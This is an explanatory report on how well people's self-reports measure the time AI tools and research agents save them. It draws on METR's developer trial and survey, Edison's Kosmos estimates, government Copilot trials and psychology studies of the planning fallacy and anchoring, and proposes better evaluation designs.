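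METR also looked for careless answers. It gave each response points for problems such as working time that added up to more than 150%, or a large gain in speed with a loss in value. About two-thirds of all respondents had at least one such problem, and METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses. Most of the main results hold under stricter or looser rules, but the median for speed can change.

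The sample is a bigger problem than the careless answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. People who use AI heavily or have unusual opinions about it may have been more willing to fill in a long survey, and METR has no answers from nonparticipants to compare with theirs.

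METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about METR's earlier experiment, in which developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Alternatively, they may have overreacted to it, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

METR then examined the answers of the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of AI agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining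 two. METR confirmed none of the seven people's reported gains, but because it examined only very high answers, it could not have found people who had underestimated theirs.

Finally, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. Losing a tool that raises the value of a worker's output 1.4-fold reduces that value by 29% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4), while losing one that doubles it reduces it by 50%. The median salary answer therefore matches the lowest of the three medians for value, but this may be a coincidence. Most of the value goes to the employer rather than the worker, some people offered more than their whole salary, and METR had Claude estimate salaries from each person's employer and location. METR suggests that a future study ask employers instead and take the tools away from some participants.

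### Designing a better poll

Surveys remain useful because the alternatives take so much work. If the seven Kosmos answers are right, checking them all by doing the work by hand would take 43 months. Surveys can also cover many kinds of work at once, and AI companies can use them for models that nobody outside has access to. METR expects controlled experiments to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants will have to put in more effort to work without it. Despite the objection to the 4x figure, Greenblatt considers careful surveys one of the best current ways to measure uplift inside AI companies.

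The results so far are hard to compare, because each poll put a different question to a different kind of respondent.

| Poll | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues | 7 scientists, probably co-authors | Calendar time for their laboratory, and number of staff | 6.14 months |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 staff | Gain in productivity | +50% |
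| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 130 staff | "Productivity uplift", exact question unpublished | About 4x |
| Buck and colleagues | 13 scientists, all co-authors | Speedup, in bands | 2–3x from seven, over 10x from four |
| METR, speed | 349 technical workers | Change in time to complete tasks | 3x |
| METR, value | The same 349 | Change in value produced | 1.4x to 2x |

An evaluator of an agent like Kosmos could ask a scientist how many hours one named person would have worked to produce the findings the scientist intends to use, rather than how much calendar time a laboratory would have taken. Asking a second question in different terms would show how firm the answer is.

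METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they are used to judging whether spending on AI pays off. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample. Both would give up some breadth for better-informed answers. With a research agent, the evaluator could also ask a scientist in the same field who didn't work on the project.

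Edison asked the scientists for estimates only after they had seen the output. An evaluator could also ask, before a run, how much time the scientist would set aside for the question in a normal research plan. That answer can't depend on how impressive the report looks, though the scientist doesn't yet know what the analysis will find. Publishing both estimates would show how much seeing the output changed the scientists' answers.

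Blinding people to the number of cycles makes the comparison between short and long runs fairer, but it doesn't test whether the six-month estimate is accurate. To test that, an evaluator could mix the agent's reports with reports of research that people had done by hand in a known number of working hours. All the reports would have the same format, and scientists would estimate the time for each without being told which were which. If they typically guessed six months for human projects that had taken three, the evaluator would have a reason to halve their estimates for the agent.

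## Experiments that compared what people said with measured time

METR ran a check of this kind on software developers in early 2025, a year before its survey. It compared the time developers thought AI had saved them with records of how long similar tasks took with and without AI, but it didn't mix human work with AI output. METR's own staff may have had this experiment in mind when they reported such modest gains.

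### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

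Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then decided by a simulated coin flip whether to allow AI on that task. Developers completed 136 tasks where they could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and 110 where they had to work without AI. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

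After each task, the developer wrote down the minutes of active work, including any changes a reviewer had asked for but not the days spent waiting for the review. The "measured" time in this trial is therefore also a self-report, but an easier one, because developers didn't have to imagine how long they would have worked under other conditions. METR checked these notes against screen recordings. For the tasks it could compare, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the notes.

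The recordings also showed that most developers followed the rules on AI use. METR's reviewers labelled 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found AI use in 3 of them. When AI was allowed, developers did not use it in about one in six recordings.

In an exit survey, METR asked the developers how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. They answered with a multiple, such as 2 for twice as fast or 0.5 for half as fast. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the trial and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer, and the rest up to $100.

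The table shows what each group's average answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 min | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 min | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 min | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 min | −20% |
| Recorded time | 119 min | +19% |

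The 95% interval for the measured change in time runs from +2% to +39%. Before the trial, the developers' average forecast was 43 percentage points too optimistic. After weeks of working with and without AI, their average estimate was still 39 points too optimistic.

### The error in terms of unaided time

A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think it would have taken 119 ÷ 0.8 = 149 minutes by hand. It would actually have taken about 100. On average, the developers' beliefs therefore implied an unaided time about 50% longer than the real one. Across METR's interval, the overstatement would range from 28% to 74%. Edison asked its seven scientists to estimate the same quantity, unaided time.

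The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. They also had some idea of where AI would help. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they expected AI to save more time, and AI didn't slow them down at all on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

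The slowdown itself may be weak evidence about today's tools. In METR's later trial, with tools from late 2025, returning developers took less time with AI than without it. Becker and colleagues also found signs that AI helped less in the original study because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large and complex. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

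The gap between belief and recorded time is harder to explain by old tools. Better models change how much time people save, but they don't obviously help people judge how long the same job would have taken by hand. The developers were also free to stop using AI whenever it seemed to slow them down, and they mostly kept using it. Some may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, but their answers in the exit survey were about time.

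Still, this is one estimate from 16 people, and developers who relied heavily on AI may have declined to join a trial that took it away half the time. The format of the exit survey may also explain part of METR's gap. Before the tasks, the developers gave two times in minutes or hours, but afterwards they gave one multiple, and the climate scientists who wrote a report with Google's assistant gave quite different answers in hours and in multiples. The format can't explain the whole gap, because the developers' forecasts in minutes or hours were even more optimistic. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) adds some support, reporting that people in short controlled experiments overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks.

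### How slow is 19% slower?

METR published the data for each task, and the independent researcher Lijo reanalysed it in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). Lijo reproduced METR's 19% exactly, but also got 24% and 34% by summarising the same 246 tasks differently.

Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, and with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other takes 120. METR's method works with proportional changes, so the halving and the doubling cancel out and the typical change is zero. But the two tasks together now take 150 minutes instead of 120, which is 25% more. In METR's data, the typical task took 18.8% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24.0%. Lijo attributes the difference to the times with AI being more spread out, so that the occasional very slow task added many hours.

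Both of those figures correct for a chance imbalance in the random assignment. The tasks where METR allowed AI were slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Without that correction, total hours were 33.7% higher. METR also reported this figure but used the corrected one as its headline.

For a laboratory that pays by the hour, the 24% is the more useful number. It corresponds to a speedup of 0.81.

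With only 16 developers, the width of the interval also depends on the statistical method. Lijo's preferred method gives −0.2% to +41.6% for the typical task, which just includes no change. One could therefore doubt that AI slowed these developers down, but it would be much harder to argue that it saved them 20% of their time.

### Why nobody knows which tasks AI sped up

Lijo also calculated that AI helped on somewhere between 2.6% and 82.1% of tasks. The range is so wide because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so METR can't compare the two times for the same task.

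Imagine three tasks, and two different ways in which AI might affect them:

| | Time without AI | With AI, possibility A | With AI, possibility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 60 min | 70 min | 130 min |
| Task 2 | 90 min | 100 min | 70 min |
| Task 3 | 120 min | 130 min | 100 min |
| Average | 90 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| Tasks on which AI helped | | none | two of three |

In both cases, the times with AI are 70, 100 and 130 minutes, but in a different order. A trial with thousands of tasks like these would produce the same two lists of times, one with AI and one without, either way. It would show that AI adds ten minutes on average, but not whether it adds a little to every task or saves time on most and adds a lot to a few.

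One developer in METR's trial, who was new to a particular programming feature, said a task would have taken three more hours without AI. That may well be true, even though AI slowed developers down on average, but the trial can't confirm it because nobody did that task without AI. Repeating the task without AI wouldn't settle the matter, since the developer would already know the solution. A randomised trial can test beliefs about AI's average effect on a group of tasks, but not a claim about a single task.

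### Office assistants and official records

Government trials of AI assistants have included far more people than METR's, but they have relied mostly on what users reported. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, a trial across several departments, 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without the assistant. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports a headline result of 26 minutes saved per person per day, or about two weeks a year. In a separate trial at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 90% of users said Copilot saved them time, and a statistical model estimated the saving at 19 minutes a day.

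The UK's Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), was more cautious about such answers. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. During one week in November 2024, it asked licence holders to record in a diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they estimated it would have taken without it. About a third returned the diary. Some had entered minutes where the form asked for hours, so the evaluators checked extreme answers individually and removed some.

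The department then adjusted the savings. If someone spent 20 minutes with Copilot on a job they thought would take 50 by hand, that counted as 30 minutes saved. But if they never used the output, or only did the job because they had Copilot, it counted as 20 minutes lost. This treats the extra jobs people did because they had Copilot as worth nothing, which is the opposite extreme from counting the full 50 minutes.

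The department also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without it do tasks, because it was worried about bias in the diaries. Eleven people are too few to reliably estimate the diaries' error. Overall, the department found that Copilot saved a little time on most uses, especially writing, but added time on a few, such as scheduling meetings. It found no evidence that the savings had made people more productive, and the colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. Some of the time saved may have come at the expense of quality. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, people made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting.

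Denmark offers a much larger comparison, because its statistics office can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used answers from 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could easily affect, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They compared people who had started using chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Two years later, they found no difference between the groups in how earnings or recorded hours had changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. This was true even of workers who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

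Recorded hours can't show that these workers imagined their savings, because someone who finishes a report an hour early and starts on the next one still works a full day. In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

The reported savings were also small. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* puts the average in the study's 2025 version at 2.8% of working time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. If everyone had gone home that much earlier, the records should have shown it, but only barely. The Danish results therefore show that reported savings haven't reduced the hours employers pay for, but they don't show whether the savings were real.

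In the survey, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Users' own estimates of time saved would miss this work, because users have no reason to subtract hours that their use of AI adds for someone else.

### When self-reports agree

Some evidence is more favourable to self-reports. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied employees of JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In an anonymous survey, technical staff rated the coding agents they had used in the past week. In 91% of the ratings that covered that week, they said the agent had saved them time, with a median of 10 hours.

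People who reported more hours saved also tended to rate the agent's effect on their productivity higher. The correlation was 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and almost the same for ratings of efficiency. Agarwal and colleagues take this as some evidence that the reported hours are valid. The correlation between hours saved and ratings of mental load was only 0.11. This supports their view a little, because if people who liked the agent had simply rated it well on everything, that correlation would have been higher too.

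A correlation can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose three engineers saved −2, 0 and 2 hours, and each overestimated by 10. They would report 8, 10 and 12 hours, which correlates perfectly with the truth, although AI saved the group no time overall. The correlation here is between two opinions that each person gave in the same survey, one about hours saved and one about productivity. Someone who guesses high on hours because they had a good week with the agent will probably guess high on productivity too.

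The survey also contains signs of task substitution. In 58% of the ratings, people said the agent had let them complete tasks in the past month that they would otherwise have skipped. They reported a median saving of 12 hours for the week, compared with 4 for everyone else. Some of those hours may be time that the extra tasks would have taken without the agent. But these people also used the agents for more kinds of work, and Agarwal and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

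JetBrains also keeps records of its engineers' work, but these records don't show how much time the agents save. Agarwal and colleagues had five weeks of data on 404 engineers' commits (changes saved to the company's code) and on their use of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used at least 39 times as many tokens as light ones. Neither count measures time, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can compare an engineer's reported 10 hours with that engineer's records.

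*Evolving with AI* (2026) used both a survey and usage logs, and their results pointed in the same direction. Of the developers surveyed, 82.3% said AI had raised their productivity. In the logs, AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for non-users. But typing more isn't the same as saving time, and the people who chose to use AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

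*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who finished the design tasks took 20% less time with AI and rated the work 16% easier. Most of the gain went to product managers, while professional designers saved no significant amount of time overall. Work can therefore feel easier with AI and also take less time, but the experiment doesn't show that people can estimate how much time they save.

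Other self-reports are inconsistent with each other. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea and asked AI users separately how AI had changed the time their tasks took and how much they produced. Recent users reported spending 3.8% less time on average, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spend the saved time on leisure at work. That would explain the low correlation, but so would large random errors in the answers.

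### From two-hour tasks to six-month estimates

Nobody has timed people doing the months of work that Edison attributes to a Kosmos run, so the developers' error can't be applied directly to Edison's estimate. If Edison's scientists overestimated unaided time by the same 49%, the true figure would be 6.14 ÷ 1.49 = 4.1 months. Edison got the same figure by counting papers and analyses, but the match means little. The correction comes from programmers judging tasks of about two hours, and METR's interval alone would give a range of 3.5 to 4.8 months.

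Estimating the time saved was in most ways harder for the scientists than for METR's developers. The developers knew their projects well and had recent experience of working without AI, because they did almost half of their tasks that way during the trial. A scientist reading a Kosmos report had at best an earlier project to compare it with, and may never have used some of the methods in the report. This is a reason to expect larger errors from the scientists, but not necessarily in the same direction as the developers' errors. A scientist who forgets the failed analyses and delays of earlier projects could underestimate how long the work would take without AI.

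The scientists did have one advantage over the developers, because Kosmos worked alone for up to 12 hours and they could see what it had produced. The developers worked back and forth with AI on each task, so they had to separate its contribution from their own.

If scientists are like METR's developers, their comparisons between runs may be more accurate than their estimates of the total work each run does. A scientist could be right that a 20-cycle run does about twice as much work as a 5-cycle run, but wrong that it does six months of work. Edison's poll would then be more useful for comparing versions of Kosmos than for estimating how much work any version does.

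## Why people misjudge the time AI saves them

A user's estimate of the time an agent saved depends on how long they think the work would have taken by hand and how long they think it took with the agent, and either figure can be wrong. Suppose a scientist believes that a result took 20 hours with the agent and would have taken 100 hours without it, a saving of 80 hours. If the scientist actually spent 40 hours, including time spent checking, the agent saved only 60. But if the work would also have taken 160 hours by hand, the agent saved 120, and the scientist's estimate was 40 hours too low.

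People overstate the time AI saves them when they underestimate how long a task took with it, and understate the saving when they underestimate how long the task would have taken without it. Psychologists have found both errors. Respondents to Edison's poll estimated only the time without AI, so a mistake about the time with AI can't explain an error in the six-month figure.

### The time people spend with AI

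The best evidence about how long tasks take with AI help comes from very small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or reviewing a water bottle. In one experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take them alone and with help. Then 1,001 people, some of whom had also made predictions, did the tasks either alone or with a chatbot while a hidden timer ran. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the data.

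| Average per task | Predicted | Measured | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s | +5.3 s |
| Working with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s | −42.9 s |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 s | 7.5 s | +48.2 s |

People predicted almost correctly how long they would take working alone. Nearly nine-tenths of the error in their expected saving came from underestimating the time with AI, which was twice what they had predicted. Users spent an average of 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds dealing with the answers. On the easier tasks, this made them 10 seconds slower than people who worked alone. Predictors assigned to imagine help from a highly intelligent person instead of a chatbot expected to save only about 11 seconds, so people weren't simply optimistic about any kind of help.

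*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preregistered experiment with 1,237 people. The predictors expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but the people who used it were no faster overall. Predictions for working alone were again accurate, to within three seconds on average, while tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. In the most striking case, a logic puzzle, predictors expected AI to save more than two minutes, but people who used it took almost two minutes longer than those working alone, largely because they had to work through long answers that were hard to follow.

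The same seven researchers wrote both papers and used the same design, chatbot and recruitment website in each. The experiments probably rest on separate data, because the numbers of participants and some of the tasks differ, although neither paper mentions the other. No other team has yet repeated the result.

The predictors had not just done the tasks with AI, whereas people who report a saving at work usually have. But in an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, recent experience with AI made people's beliefs about its speed slightly less accurate. The 592 participants began with two tasks, which some did with AI and others did alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly that working alone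 was faster, by a third of a point on a seven-point scale, even though people who chose AI took 7 seconds longer.

These tasks all took less than five minutes by hand, so writing a prompt could use up all the time saved. That can't happen with a task that takes a week. But people's tendency to overlook the time they spend reading and interpreting the output may carry over to research agents, since a Kosmos report contains up to 100 claims that somebody has to assess. Evaluators can have users log their hours instead of relying on their memories.

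### Why easy work may seem quick

Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. Typing a request and waiting for an answer takes little effort, so the task doesn't feel long. In their experiment, people who used AI took as long as those who worked alone but rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. Effort was a poor guide to time across all the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.26, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation in time.

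Few people time their own work, so they have to estimate from memory how long it took. If they remember the work as easy, they may conclude that it was quick. That would fit the results for AI, but it fits the results for unaided work less well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people expected unaided work to take more effort than it did, yet they predicted its duration correctly. The predictions and the measurements also came mostly from different people, so neither paper can show that those who felt the least effort misjudged the time most.

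The number of remembered steps may matter as well. In *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012), one student counted 250 sheets of paper or searched a story for spelling mistakes while another watched. With their watches off, some pairs estimated the time beforehand and others afterwards. Workers and watchers tended to make the same errors, underestimating the time for the counting task and overestimating it for the spelling task. The researchers concluded that being involved in the work did not cause the errors, and they favour the explanation that a task seems longer when people store more of it in memory.

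If they are right, using a research agent could distort a scientist's estimates of both the assisted and the unaided time. A scientist who has used Kosmos remembers writing an objective and reading a report, so the assisted time seems short. Because the report describes dozens of analyses, the scientist also imagines many steps when estimating how long the work would take by hand, which makes that estimate longer. Both errors would exaggerate the time saved. But this extrapolates from students counting paper and would need to be tested with real research.

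The estimate that developers in METR's trial overstated unaided time by about half assumes that, in the exit survey, they correctly remembered how long they had worked with AI. If AI-assisted work felt quicker to them than it was, some or all of the error was in the assisted time, and it would be wrong to apply the same correction to Edison's figure.

### The time the work would have taken by hand

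If Edison's scientists underestimated how long their own work would take, as people usually do, six months is too low. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the report that introduced the term "planning fallacy", Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have often run late before. They explained that people think through the steps of their current plan and neglect how long similar projects took.

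People usually leave delays out of their plans because each one is unlikely. Suppose a project has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of going smoothly. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project goes as smoothly as planned is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding some time for delays rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their original estimate.

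*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared students' predictions of when they would submit their undergraduate thesis with when they did. On average, they expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days. Their predictions were a good guide to who would finish sooner, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. As with METR's developers, the estimates were better for comparing times than for predicting how long the work would take.

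In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, and past experience only 7%. To avoid this problem, Edison's questionnaire had each scientist first recall an earlier project and how long it had taken. But when Buehler and colleagues had students recall their usual completion times first, their predictions were still too optimistic. The optimism disappeared only when students also had to describe how their past experience might apply to the new assignment. Even then, individual predictions were no more accurate, because some were now too long and others too short. Removing the optimism would still improve a poll that uses only the average.

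People asked to recall earlier projects may also remember them as shorter than they were. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008), people tended to overestimate the length of tasks that took less than 2 minutes and underestimate longer ones, up to the 15 minutes that the study covered, both when remembering and when predicting. The chatbot experiments used tasks that took about a minute and a half by hand, close to the point where people switch from overestimating to underestimating. That may be why people's predictions for working alone were so accurate on average, and it is a reason not to assume that they would be as accurate about months of research.

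Records can correct a faulty memory of how long a task took. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long they had actually taken on a similar task, such as counting paper or writing an essay, and found that their next predictions were more accurate. A laboratory could likewise look up when it received the data for an earlier project and when it finished the analysis, instead of relying on memory.

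There are also reasons to doubt that the planning fallacy affected Edison's poll much. A student writing a thesis wants to finish soon, and Buehler and colleagues argue that people explain away past delays when they dislike what those delays imply. Edison's scientists weren't going to do the work by hand, so a long estimate implied nothing unpleasant for them. If anything, it made the results they had just received look more valuable.

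They were in some ways more like outsiders judging someone else's project. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, outsiders predicted that students would finish an assignment in 8.5 days on average, 25% more than the 6.8 days the students took. The students had predicted 5.5 days, which was 19% too low. However, Roy and colleagues found no such difference when the observer watched the work, and they list three earlier studies that also found none. Asking a scientist from outside the project for the estimate may remove a personal stake in the result, but it won't necessarily remove the bias.

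### What could push the estimate up

People tend to overestimate how long unfamiliar tasks will take, but a little experience can reverse the error. In an origami experiment, students who had never made a paper rabbit expected to spend 20 minutes making three, but spent 11. Other students, who estimated the time only after making the rabbits, thought they had spent 10 minutes when they had spent 13.5.

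A scientist who reads a Kosmos report may have no experience with some of the methods in it. A biologist who has never used a particular statistical technique might allow three weeks to learn and apply it, while a colleague who knows it could finish in two days. Both estimates could be right because they are for different people. An evaluator can deal with this by deciding beforehand whose time to estimate and then asking someone who uses the method regularly.

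The way an evaluator presents the question can also shift the answer. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. Researchers tested it by asking software professionals to estimate the hours needed for the same piece of work. They told some of them what the customer expected, and also told them to ignore it:

| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
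|---|---|
| None given | 160 hours |
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

Even the absurdly low expectation of four hours lowered the estimates. If a beta tester had heard from Edison or a colleague that Kosmos does "months" of work, the claim would probably have influenced their estimate even if they were told to disregard it. No one outside Edison has reported whether the seven scientists heard such a claim.

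The form of the question can also change people's estimates. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a job would need and others how much of it they could complete in a given number of hours. The second group's answers implied much less effort for the same work. In another experiment, professionals who estimated a small task in hours gave a figure of 45, while those who estimated it in workdays gave the equivalent of 88 hours, based on their own definition of a workday. For a larger task, the figures were 224 and 335 hours.

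These experiments compared estimates with each other, not with the time the work took, so they don't show that 45 hours was more accurate than 88. In software, where estimates are usually too low, the larger unit may have made them more accurate. But an evaluator comparing two agents should at least use the same unit for both, since switching from workdays to hours could halve the result without any change in the agents.

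A long, polished report could anchor a user's estimate of the time saved even if it mentions no number of hours. Researchers gave two groups of software developers the same specification, but added a long paragraph of irrelevant background to one group's copy. That group's median estimate was 90 hours, compared with 66 for the other group. The researchers ran a similar test with software companies that were paid for their estimates, using a short and a long version of the same specification, and the length made little difference. Experienced scientists may be similarly hard to mislead, but they may not be, since they don't normally have to estimate how long a report they have just read would have taken to produce.

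Edison's "scaling law" is the finding that estimates of unaided time rose with the number of cycles. It is harder to interpret if report length also affects the estimates, because longer runs do more work but may also produce longer reports. An evaluator could separate the two effects by giving scientists reports of equal length from short and long runs. If the estimates still doubled between 5 and 20 cycles, length alone would not explain the increase.

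A report can also impress people so much that they give an extreme estimate. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of similar books and therefore predicts that its sales will be in the top 5%. Sales also depend on many other things, so the best prediction is closer to the average. Similarly, suppose a scientist reads a report that looks like eight months of work, but projects of this kind take the laboratory three months on average. If impressions only moderately predict the hours behind a report, a better estimate might be halfway between the two, at 5.5 months.

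Users may also overlook the shortcuts an expert would take. If an agent ran 30 analyses to reach a result, they may add up the time for all 30, though an expert would have tried the five most promising and stopped. Users may also count work they would never have done by hand, which inflates the saving even if they estimate the hours for each task correctly. Asking users which findings they would have pursued without AI, and how, would address both problems.

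### Who answers and who asks

Errors that cancel out across a whole group may not cancel out among the people who answer. Suppose ten scientists judge a run that did four months of work. Five of them guess six months and five guess two, so the average is exactly right. If all five who guessed high take part in the poll, but only two of the others do, the average of the seven answers is

(5 × 6 + 2 × 2) ÷ 7 = 4.9 months.

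The result is now more than 20% too high, even though nobody has changed their answer. Scientists who volunteer to test an agent may be especially likely to favor it, and those it disappointed may be less likely to finish a questionnaire. An evaluator can reduce this problem by surveying a random sample of everyone who ran the agent and reporting how many declined to take part.

Edison's respondents probably had a stake in the result as co-authors, but they could have exaggerated without meaning to. A scientist unsure whether a project would take four months or six can honestly choose six. The phrase "the same conclusion" was also vague, so one scientist could count only the analysis while another included learning the literature and waiting for a colleague.

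Politeness may also have raised the estimates, because scientists may not want to tell the people who have just run the agent for them that it did only two weeks of work. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check how accurate their predictions were. Those students were just as optimistic as the others, so a wish to make a good impression did not seem to explain the planning fallacy. But the students were judging their own work, not a product made by the people asking, so the experiment can't rule out politeness in Edison's poll. An outside organisation could test for it by collecting anonymous answers and comparing them with answers given directly to the company.

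Rewarding accuracy might not solve the problem. Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate durations even when they are penalized for it. Edison also could not have rewarded its scientists for accuracy, because nobody knew the right answer.

### Which way the six months might be wrong

One could try to correct Edison's figure of 6.14 months by applying the error found in a study of something else. The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they had predicted. If the seven scientists underestimated their work to the same degree, a run does 6.14 × 1.64 = 10 months of work. The outsiders' estimates for other students' assignments were 25% too high, and the same correction here gives 6.14 ÷ 1.25 = 4.9 months. Using the error of METR's developers gives 4.1 months, if all of that error was in their estimates of the unaided time.

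None of these is a sound correction. The studies cover a thesis, a computer assignment and short programming tasks, and in the first two the researchers measured when students finished, not how many hours they worked. But the results show that a well-documented bias could move the figure by months in either direction, so we can't assume that the six months must be too high on the grounds that people overestimate what AI does for them.

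The experiments on the speedup illusion don't settle the direction of the error either. They used AI, large samples and hidden timers, but they found that people misjudge the time they spend working with AI, which Edison's question left out. That is good reason to distrust a user who subtracts a remembered ten hours of checking from the six months. The six months is an estimate of unaided time, which people in those experiments judged fairly well, but on tasks that took only a minute or two.

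The table lists each bias and its likely effect on the estimated saving. All but the first would affect the six-month figure in the same direction.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the estimated saving | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimating time spent with AI | Too high; no effect on the six months | Yu and colleagues; *The efficiency-gain illusion* | Log hours of preparation, prompting and checking |
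| Planning fallacy | Too low | Buehler and colleagues, for people's own projects | Ask how long similar projects took, and how this one would differ |
| Remembering past work as shorter than it was | Too low | Roy and Christenfeld, for tasks of 2 to 15 minutes | Look up recorded durations |
| Unfamiliar methods | Too high | Origami experiment | Ask someone who uses the method regularly |
| Anchors and wording | Either | Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, and other software experiments | Mention no figures, and keep the question and unit the same |
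| Long or impressive reports | Probably too high | Mixed results in software | Show reports of equal length |
| Overlooked shortcuts and extra tasks | Too high | Developers and office workers report doing extra tasks; shortcuts untested | Ask what the user would have done without AI |
| Enthusiastic volunteers, co-authors and politeness | Probably too high | Plausible, but not measured in Edison's poll | Choose users at random and have an outsider ask them |

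## Counting papers and analyses and assigning hours to each

Edison's second estimate, based on counting papers and analyses, avoids many of these biases because nobody has to remember or imagine how long a whole project takes. Anyone can redo the calculation with different assumptions, and reasonable changes move the result from four months to two or six.

### The calculation

Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a full paper and 2 hours to complete an analysis in a notebook. For an average run, this gives:

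- *reading* = 1,500 papers × 0.25 hours = 375 hours
- *analysis* = 166 analyses × 2 hours = 332 hours
- *total* = 707 hours ÷ 174 hours a month = 4.1 months

A month of 174 hours means 40 hours every week, with no holidays, meetings or teaching. The sum also leaves out planning and writing. If a person took a week to write each of a run's three or four reports, that would add 120 to 160 hours, or 0.7 to 0.9 months.

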